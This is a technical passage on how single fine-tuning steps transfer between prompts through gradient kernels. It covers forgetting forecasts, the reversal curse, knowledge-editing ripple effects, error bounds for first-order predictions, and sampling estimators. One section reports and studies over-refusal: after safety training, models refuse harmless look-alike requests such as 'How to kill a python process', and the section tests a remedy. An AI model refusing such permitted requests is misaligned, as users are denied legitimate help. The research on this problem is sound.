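This example is also evidence against the identity kernel. Under that kernel, the logit of a token with almost no probability barely changes. Yet these two logits moved by more than 3, while the logit of "Behavior", which begins the right answer to the research question, rose by only 0.84.

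Jin and Ren's forecast starts from the kernel formula. A step on the corrected example, u, moves its own logits and those of an old example, o, through the same residual. Eliminating the residual gives

Δz(o) ≈ K(o, u) K(u, u)⁻¹ Δz(u)

The logit changes on the corrected example therefore determine those on the old one. If the kernels stay constant, this also holds over 30 steps, because the residuals add up in the same way for both examples. But computing the full kernel for every old example takes too much computation, so Jin and Ren instead used either the kernel of the output layer alone or a small kernel that they trained on past cases of forgetting.

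Two other forecasts, which don't use logits, serve as comparisons. The simpler one flags old examples that earlier corrections often broke. The other learns a similarity score between examples directly from past cases and also accounts for how often each old example breaks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of forecast failures that happen with the share of actual failures that were forecast. A perfect forecast scores 100. FLAN-T5 here is the 780-million-parameter version.

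| Forecast | BART0, output layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5, output layer trained | FLAN-T5, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that often break | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| Output-layer kernel | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Trained kernel | 73.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 40.9 |
| Learned similarity score | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

The output-layer kernel predicts transfer fairly well when training changes only the output layer, where it is the true kernel. It fails when training changes every layer, which suggests that most of the transfer then goes through the lower layers. Nobody tested the full kernel, so this failure isn't evidence against the kernel formula.

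The forecasts helped preserve BART0's accuracy on old tasks. Jin and Ren corrected a sequence of the model's errors, occasionally retraining it on old examples. Its accuracy on the old tasks fell by 9.3% without this retraining, 5.8% with randomly chosen examples and 1.6% with the examples flagged by the best forecast.

### Some answers are fragile whatever the model learns

The simplest forecast does quite well without using the correction at all. Jin and Ren (2024) followed this up on a larger scale in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo models on each of 85 whole tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents of the kind used in pretraining. Multiplying one number for the task by one number for the document explained over half of the variation in these increases. The sum of three such products explained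 at least 69%.

We can therefore predict much of a new task's effect on old examples from its effect on a small sample of them. Using 30 sampled examples per task, Jin and Ren reached an F1 score of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing.

Familiarity from pretraining seems to be one thing that protects examples from being forgotten. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry text and measured forgetting on 50,000 older instruction examples. Examples that were already likely under the original base model showed about a quarter as much forgetting as unfamiliar ones, even when the instruction-tuned model's loss on the two groups was the same before the chemistry training.

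The effect on other prompts also depends on what the model learns, including the form of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on jigsaw puzzles, 200 steps on bare answers cut its score for locating objects in images from 88.8 to 6.1. With solutions that included GPT-4o's reasoning, the score was still 74.2 after 4,100 steps. Scores fell most on older tasks whose answers look like the puzzle's.

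Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a first-order model over runs of 40 steps. For each fact, they tracked the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest rival. The first-order model accurately predicted how small parameter changes would shift this gap, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of actual forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the first-order model.

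### Refusals that spread to harmless questions

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing harmless ones too, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used Ren and Sutherland's influence formula to study why. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The training took three or four passes through the data, or roughly 500 to 650 steps, far more than a single update.

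Refusals of harmful and harmless look-alike prompts rose together. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 95% of harmful prompts, but it answered only 34% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test made of such look-alikes. Even for an ordinary question about how hurricanes form, the estimated probability of a refusal reached about 10% early in training. (The estimate adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Some of these are the beginnings of others, so it counts some refusals twice.)

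Lu and colleagues applied the formula only to the first token of the response, because the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. For 25 prompts of each kind, they estimated the size of the kernel between pairs of prompts, relative to its size between a prompt and itself. This ratio was high between harmful and look-alike prompts throughout training.

They treat the rise in refusals as proportional to this number, but a large kernel can also make refusals less likely. The look-alike prompts were closer to the ordinary ones than the ordinary ones were to each other. Training on 20,000 helpful answers should therefore also have made helpful answers to the look-alikes much more likely, and kernel size alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

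Their remedy provides better evidence. Before the safety training, they trained the lower half of the model to give harmful and look-alike prompts different internal activity, and kept the later layers fixed. Lu and colleagues prove that the similarity of this activity limits how large the kernel can be. Lowering this limit doesn't guarantee a smaller kernel, but they also measured the kernel between the two kinds of prompt, and it shrank substantially.

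| Model and training | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety training only | 34% | 95% |
| Look-alikes added to the safety training | 53% | 95% |
| Activity separated first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety training only | 59% | 93% |
| Look-alikes added to the safety training | 59% | 91% |
| Activity separated first | 85% | 91% |

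Separating the activity helped more than adding the same look-alike prompts to the training data with helpful answers. This supports the idea that similarity inside the model causes refusals to spread, although the extra stage may have changed other things. The extra stage also lowered Llama-3-8B's scores on several general knowledge tests, by up to 6 points.

### The reversal curse

Training on an example sometimes has almost no effect on related prompts where a person would expect it to help. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that models trained on facts of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Training didn't make the correct reversed answer more likely, and larger models did no better. These experiments fine-tuned models on whole sets of facts, so the failure isn't due to too few training steps.

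The paper suggests that the gradient is "myopic". Training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A, because that helps the model predict B, but the step doesn't reward adding information about A to the representation of B.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked this out for a very simple model in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. In the model's simplest version, the logit of token j after token i is the entry Θ(i, j) in a table of weights. A step on "i, then j" raises Θ(i, j) and lowers the other entries in row i. The reverse prediction depends on Θ(j, i), which is in row j, so the step leaves it unchanged. In terms of the kernel, the two prefixes' hidden states are at right angles.

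More realistic models represent tokens as long lists of numbers. Random lists are nearly at right angles, so a little of the push can get through. Zhu and colleagues prove that for long enough lists, with high probability,

reverse loss now / reverse loss at start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at start)^ε

where ε can be as small as we like if the lists are long enough. With ε = 0.01, when the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its own. The bound holds throughout training, even though the training data contains many other pairs in both directions, from which the model could have learned the general rule. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer: training only on forward facts leaves the weights that would store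 the reverse facts at zero.

The reversal curse, in which a step on "A is B" fails to help "B is A", is consistent with the symmetry of the kernel. Symmetry means only that a step on "B is A" has exactly the same effect on "A is B", and that effect can be small in both directions.

The reversal curse depends on how the model represents facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial networks of related facts. The models developed an internal structure in which changing one fact also changed its reverse. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, trained a model so that later gradient updates would have the same effect as putting the new text in the prompt. In this report's terms, they trained the kernel to transfer more. The model did better on reversal tasks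 and could answer questions about a passage after a single update.

Other remedies may teach the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied methods that hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Reversal worked only if the training also made the model predict A. Their measurements of the model's internal activity suggest that it stored the two directions as separate entries.

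### Predicting the side effects of a new fact

If transfer depends on gradients, comparing the gradients of two facts should help predict whether a change to one affects the other. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* using GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two answers' probabilities. They changed facts with ROME and MEMIT, editing methods that calculate a targeted change to a few weight matrices instead of taking ordinary SFT steps.

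In one example, the edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, and the model should then infer that he speaks Arabic. Across such related facts, GradSim had a positive correlation with transfer of up to 0.85. The data form two clusters, probably of successful and failed edits, which may account for part of that correlation.

After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar. When asked which language he speaks, models still tended to say "Syria", and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. But an edit in English or Chinese carried over poorly to the same question in the other language, where the gradient similarity was close to zero.

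GradSim did not predict changes in facts that should have stayed the same. Qin and colleagues see this as a sign that the measure is specific to related knowledge. But the first-order formula applies equally to wanted and unwanted changes, so this looks more like a failure of the measure. It may fail because it uses the gradients of the old answers, such as "United States", while the edit raises the probability of a new answer.

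Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, studied side effects on facts from unrelated subjects, using five editing methods on three models and 1,000 pairs of facts per model. GradSim's rank correlation with the size of the side effect was between 0.31 and 0.69. Comparing the model's activity for the two facts at one middle layer gave correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. They chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, which probably raises both sets of figures.

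The advantage of the middle layer makes sense for these methods because they change weights in the middle of the network. Their direct effect on another fact therefore depends on how similar the activity there is for the two facts. GradSim compares gradients across the whole model, including parameters that the edit doesn't change.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found a similar split between wanted and unwanted effects. Across five editing methods on the model GPT-J, 63% of the related facts that should have changed did change, but 65% of those that should have stayed the same also changed. A measure of how strongly facts' parameters move together correlated with the wanted changes for most methods, and more weakly with the unwanted ones. The clearest warning sign of unwanted changes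 was that the facts to be preserved lay close together inside the model.

### When similar meaning misleads

People judge two prompts as related if they mean similar things. A gradient depends on the words in the prompt and on the token the model has to predict next, so comparing two prompts by their gradients can lead to a different judgment of whether they are related.

| Change | Test | Similarity inside the model | Result |
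|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | Harmless request in similar words | Large kernel | Refusals spread |
| "He is a citizen of Syria" | "He is not a citizen of" | Very similar gradients | "Syria" spreads |
| A fact in one language | The same fact in another | Gradients nearly at right angles | Little transfer |
| "A is B" | "B is A" | Zero in the simplest model | Little or no transfer |

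Judging by meaning, the first two changes should not affect other prompts, while the last two should. The direction of the measurements inside the model matches this expectation in all four cases.

Gradient comparisons are less reliable for finer distinctions, and it matters which parameters they include. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a model on a single arithmetic question to abstain when it can't know the answer, using targets from the model itself instead of ordinary SFT. The model then abstained in other subjects too. Gradient similarity over the whole model had little to do with which training question worked best. The paper's explanation is that the useful overlap was in the upper layers, while the comparison also counted differences in the lower ones.

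How far training moves the model also matters. In Jin and Ren's whole-task experiments, the inner product of the two gradients correlated with forgetting at only 0.06. Replacing the training gradient with the actual change in the weights gave a correlation of essentially zero, so the initial gradient's direction wasn't the only problem. Text similarity predicted forgetting no better.

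## How far a first-order prediction can be trusted

The formulas for the success probability J describe one small step of plain gradient descent. The more sharply J curves in the direction of the update, the smaller the step has to be.

### The exact change and its remainder

Taylor's theorem gives the exact change in J after one step:

J(new) − J(old) = η × (∇J · g_u) + (η²/2) × (g_uᵀ M g_u)

As before, g_u is the gradient of the log-probability of the training completion. M is the matrix of second derivatives of J, taken at some point between the old and the new parameters. The first term is the first-order prediction and the second is the remainder. The theorem guarantees that a suitable point exists but doesn't locate it, so in practice we can only bound the remainder. If the curvature of J along the step is never larger than L in either direction, then

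size of the remainder ≤ (η²/2) × L × |g_u|²

where |g_u| is the length of the gradient. Doubling the learning rate doubles the prediction and quadruples the bound, and so does doubling the length of the gradient.

The prediction is certain to have the right sign if it is larger than this bound, which means

η < 2 × |∇J · g_u| / (L × |g_u|²)

Suppose g_u has length 10, ∇J has length 1 and L is 0.1. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.5, their inner product is 5, and the predicted sign is guaranteed to be correct for any learning rate below 1. If the cosine is 0.01, the inner product is 0.1 and the limit drops to 0.02. Predictions of weak effects, such as those on distantly related prompts, are therefore the first to become unreliable as the learning rate rises.

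Long completions add another source of error to a first-order prediction, because small gains in many tokens compound. If a step raises the log-probability of each of 200 tokens by 0.01, the first-order formula predicts that the completion becomes 3 times as likely, but the true factor is e², or about 7.4. Predicting the change in log-probability and then taking the exponential is safer.

### The running example at larger steps

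In the running example, J starts at 0.610 and the training answer is B, which is correct but rare. The table compares the first-order prediction with the exact result under the identity kernel.

| Learning rate | J, predicted | J, exact | A, exact | B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.585 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.342 | 0.398 | 0.284 | 0.114 |
| 5 | −0.061 | 0.795 | 0.016 | 0.779 |

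The prediction is good up to a learning rate of about 1. The exact J falls to its lowest point, 0.394, at a learning rate of about 2.2, then returns to its starting value of 0.610 at about 4.0. At 5, it is well above that value, while the predicted J is negative, which is impossible. A large enough step on the rare correct answer therefore raises success, even though smaller steps lower it.

The straight-line prediction fails because B's probability grows almost exponentially at first. Each unit of learning rate raises B's logit by 1 relative to the wrong answers, so B becomes 2.7 times as likely as each of them at a learning rate of 1 and 148 times as likely at 5. A's probability can't fall below zero, so its decline must level off.

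Adding the second-order term, −0.0035η², doesn't fix this. At a learning rate of η = 1, it moves the prediction from 0.476 to 0.472, further from the exact 0.480. The third-order term, +0.0061η³, is larger than the second-order term at that rate.

All of this error comes from the softmax. The logits in the example change exactly in proportion to the learning rate, so applying the softmax to the predicted logits gives the exact probability at any step size. In a real network, the logits also change nonlinearly with the parameters, which adds a second source of error. Researchers who test whether fine-tuning is "linear" usually measure this second error. They extrapolate the logits linearly, apply the exact softmax and compare the result with the real model.

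### What real training changes

**Adam.** The Adam optimiser keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step both averages contain only the current gradient, so every parameter moves by η, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use this sign rule to approximate early training with Adam, and it fine-tuned their models about as well as Adam did. The first-order change in J becomes

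ΔJ ≈ η × (∇J · sign(g_u))

The sign rule reverses the result in the running example if the parameters are the 41 logits themselves. It raises B's logit by η and lowers each of the other 40 by η, however likely those answers are. The probabilities of A and the wrong answers then shrink by the same factor, and J rises by 0.0078 per unit of learning rate instead of falling by 0.134. Training on B originally lowered J because it pushed A's logit down strongly, whereas the sign rule lowers A's logit no more than any wrong answer's.

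The same thing happens when only the output matrix is trainable and the answer is one token. The gradient for each row of the matrix is the hidden state multiplied by that token's entry in the residual, and taking the sign discards the entry's size. The result is less clear in other cases. For longer completions, the program adds up the tokens' gradients before taking signs. If the lower layers are also trainable, they mix the logits together. After the first step, the running averages also include the gradients of earlier examples.

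The inner product g_u · (g⁺ − g⁻) therefore doesn't settle whether an Adam step raises J. A first-order prediction is still possible, but it has to use the parameter change that the optimiser actually makes:

ΔJ ≈ ∇J · Δθ

Many training programs **clip** the gradient, which means they shorten it if its length exceeds a limit. Under plain gradient descent, this acts like a smaller learning rate because the gradient's direction stays the same. Cutting the gradient to a tenth of its length divides the predicted change by 10 and the bound on the remainder by 100. Clipping has almost no effect on Adam's first step, because that step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries, which clipping doesn't change.

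**Low-rank adapters.** A popular way to save memory, called LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, A₀ and B₀, which are the only parts that train. A₀ starts with random entries and B₀ starts at zero. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *LoRA-One*, write out the first step. If G is the direction in which full fine-tuning would move the weight matrix, the step leaves A₀ unchanged and sets the other thin matrix to η A₀ᵀ G. The weights therefore change by

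η A₀ A₀ᵀ G

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the first step changes about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. To first order, the change in J is the usual inner product after a random projection onto a few directions. Malladi and colleagues prove that such a projection approximately preserves the kernel if the rank is high enough. At low rank, the projection can easily change the sign of an inner product close to zero.

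Later steps make the adapter less random. Zhang, Liu and Chen trained an adapter on a small T5 model and compared its main directions with those of the first full gradient. Their measure of misalignment fell from about 1, the value for random directions, to between 0.2 and 0.4.

**Batches.** The gradients of the examples in a batch add up, and so do their first-order effects on J. If the program sums the losses, a batch with two copies of A and one of B raises J by 0.058 per unit of learning rate, even though B alone would lower it. The remainder doesn't add up this way because it also contains a term for every pair of examples, so the effect of one example on J depends on which others are in the batch. With Adam, even the first-order effects don't add, because the sign of the summed gradient generally isn't the sum of the signs of the examples' gradients.

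**Repeated steps.** Each step changes the residual and, in a real network, the kernel too. In the earlier table, repeating the step on B five times at a learning rate of 1 took J from 0.61 to 0.48, 0.43, 0.47, 0.57 and then 0.67. The first-order formula was right about the first step but would have been badly wrong about the fifth. Even if the kernel stays constant, predicting several steps requires recomputing the residual at each one.

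### How linear is fine-tuning?

If the logits changed linearly and the kernel stayed constant throughout training, gradients computed at the start would be enough to predict the result of a whole run. Malladi and colleagues tested both conditions on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and phrased each task as filling in a missing word. For example, the model classified a film review by completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible". Both conditions held consistently on eight of the 14 tasks.

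The thresholds were generous. A task counted as linear if the straight-line extrapolation achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by less than 200% on average. Natural phrasing in the prompt also mattered. The prompt for sorting questions by type was just a colon, and a classifier built on the starting kernel reached 56% accuracy with 16 examples per class, compared with 80% for fine-tuning.

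Later papers tested larger models. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) reports that a first-order approximation held for twelve language models, but only after an initial round of training on all the tasks together, which would leave less to learn. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) tested models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on two simple tasks and reports first-order errors from 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B to about 0.0007 for CodeLlama-34B. The appendix with these figures doesn't give the distance the weights moved. Any smooth model is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the errors may be small because the weights barely changed.

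Two other papers from 2026 measure the gap between a fine-tuned model and its straight-line approximation as a KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and it is zero if they agree exactly. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* studies low-rank adapters trained on RoBERTa-base. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues) analyses published models that other groups had trained for reasoning.

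| Starting model | Training | KL divergence from the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) | SFT with adapters, grammar judgements | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa-base | SFT with adapters, film reviews | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT, mixed data | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, mathematics and code | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.04 |
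| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.05 |

Even 0.54 is a sizable divergence. In a choice between two answers, it is roughly the divergence between a model that gives one answer a probability of 99% and a model that gives it 55%. For the two runs of SFT on reasoning data, the linear approximation has failed completely. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 11.9, so extrapolating from the starting gradients is worse for these runs than making no prediction.

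The contrast with reinforcement learning probably comes more from how far each run moved the model than from the type of loss. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the straight-line approximation began to fail when they extended reinforcement learning on hard problems. The number of changed parameters isn't a reliable measure of this distance. SFT left about 70% of Qwen3-8B-Base's parameters unchanged, yet that run had the largest divergence in the table.

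Keeping the weights close to their starting point makes a first-order prediction more accurate. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning* adds a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights. For squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, the paper proves that the remaining gap between the prediction and the trained model depends on the model's initial error, the length of training, and how quickly the outputs and gradients change as the weights move. With a moderate penalty, the divergence on grammar judgements fell from 0.21 to 0.14 and accuracy stayed at about 80%. A penalty five times as strong reduced the divergence to 0.11, but accuracy dropped to 75%.

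### Does the kernel stay the same?

The evidence on whether the kernel stays stable during training is mixed. Ren shows that when a small network learns handwritten digits, the sizes of the kernel between different digits stay relatively stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps much the same direction, as when all its entries grow by a similar factor. Such a change matters little here because it has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

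*Where You Backpropagate Matters* reports how much the kernel changed when LLaMA-3-8B was fine-tuned on science questions through 100 token positions. After one pass through the data, the median alignment between the old and new kernels was 0.942, where 1 means identical up to scale, and it hardly changed over the next three passes. If this alignment is a cosine, as is usual, the angle between the kernels is about 20 degrees, and the part of the new kernel perpendicular to the old one is about a third of its total size. Large entries would keep their signs, but small ones might not. The measurements are for individual layers, so they probably compare hidden states and cover only part of the full kernel.

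Nguyen and colleagues found that the kernel was much less stable under SFT than under reinforcement learning. They computed the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples before and after each kind of training, and measured how much each entry changed relative to its original value. Most of the changes were close to zero after reinforcement learning, but they were much larger and more varied after SFT. This measure exaggerates changes in entries that start near zero, but it does so for both kinds of training.

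This is a problem for theories of whole training runs. Huang and colleagues assume a stable kernel and cite earlier measurements on SFT runs of limited length as support. The assumption may be reasonable for their own short runs, but it looks doubtful for long SFT on reasoning data.

A one-step prediction uses the kernel at the current parameters, so it doesn't require this assumption. The kernel only has to stay nearly constant during that step, and none of these experiments measured whether it does.

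### Measuring the change by sampling

The direct way to find out what a step did to J is to sample completions before and after it and compare the fractions that are correct. With n independent samples on each side, the standard error of the difference is

√( [J₀(1 − J₀) + J₁(1 − J₁)] / n )

where J₀ and J₁ are the values before and after.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change with the usual 5% significance test, we need

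n ≈ 7.85 × [J₀(1 − J₀) + J₁(1 − J₁)] / (J₁ − J₀)²

Detecting a fall in J, the probability of a correct answer, from 0.61 to 0.60 takes about 37,500 samples before the training step and another 37,500 after it. With half as many, the test would miss the change about half the time. Detection takes fewer samples when J is near 0 or 1. For example, detecting a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 takes about 8,200 samples before the step and 8,200 after it.

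If the goal is an average over many prompts, the samples can be spread across them. Using the same prompts before and after the training step is best, because differences in difficulty would otherwise add noise.

### Reusing the old samples

A cheaper method samples only once. We draw N completions from the old model, mark each one correct (s = 1) or incorrect (s = 0), and compute its probability under the old and the new model. The ratio of new to old probability is the completion's weight, w. The estimate is

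ΔJ ≈ (1/N) × sum over samples of (w − 1) × s

Weighting each of the old model's completions by the ratio of its new probability to its old one gives an estimate that is exactly right on average, because the weights turn an average over the old model's completions into an average over the new model's. Both probabilities must be computed under the same sampling method, and that method must not exclude any completion that the new model could write.

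For a small step, reweighting needs far fewer samples than the direct method. Much of the noise in the direct method comes from chance differences in how many correct answers each set contains. Reweighting uses the same answers to estimate the probability before and after the step, so most of this noise cancels. The table shows the standard deviation for one sample (or one pair of samples) in the running example. The standard error is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples (or pairs).

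| Learning rate | True change in J | Reweighting | Separate samples before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.013 | 0.020 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −0.130 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | +0.185 | 7.7 | 0.63 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate from 100 reweighted samples has a standard error of 0.002, which is small enough to show the change clearly. The direct method would need about 21,000 samples on each side of the step to detect the change reliably.

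Scoring incorrect answers as −1 instead of 0, then halving the result, can reduce the noise further. The estimate now also uses the incorrect samples, and it stays correct on average because the weights average 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, this lowers the standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.009.

At a learning rate of 5, reweighting becomes unreliable. B now has a probability of 0.78 but had a probability of only 0.01 when the samples were drawn, so each B that appears has a weight of 78. There is a 37% chance that 100 samples contain no B. The estimate would then typically show J falling by about 0.59, when it actually rose by 0.185.

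A common warning sign of such failures is a small effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which occurs when a few weights dominate. This measure can't detect completions missing from the sample, so in the case with no B it would be about 45 out of 100, which looks acceptable. The average weight is a better check here, because it should be close to 1 but would be only about 0.22.

Long completions make the weights more extreme, because the logarithm of a completion's weight is the sum of the changes in its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a completion has 1,000 tokens, the step changes each token's log-probability independently, and the total change is normally distributed.

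| Typical change per token | What 1,000 samples are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 900 |
| 0.05 | about 80 |
| 0.1 | less than 1 |

When the weights vary this much, fresh samples from the new model are the better choice.

For small steps, we can also test the first-order prediction with a single set of old samples. We take the step at several learning rates, always from the same starting parameters, and divide each estimated change in J by the learning rate. This ratio is nearly constant where the first-order term dominates. In the running example, the exact ratios are −0.134 at a learning rate of 0.1, −0.130 at 1, −0.106 at 2 and +0.037 at 5.
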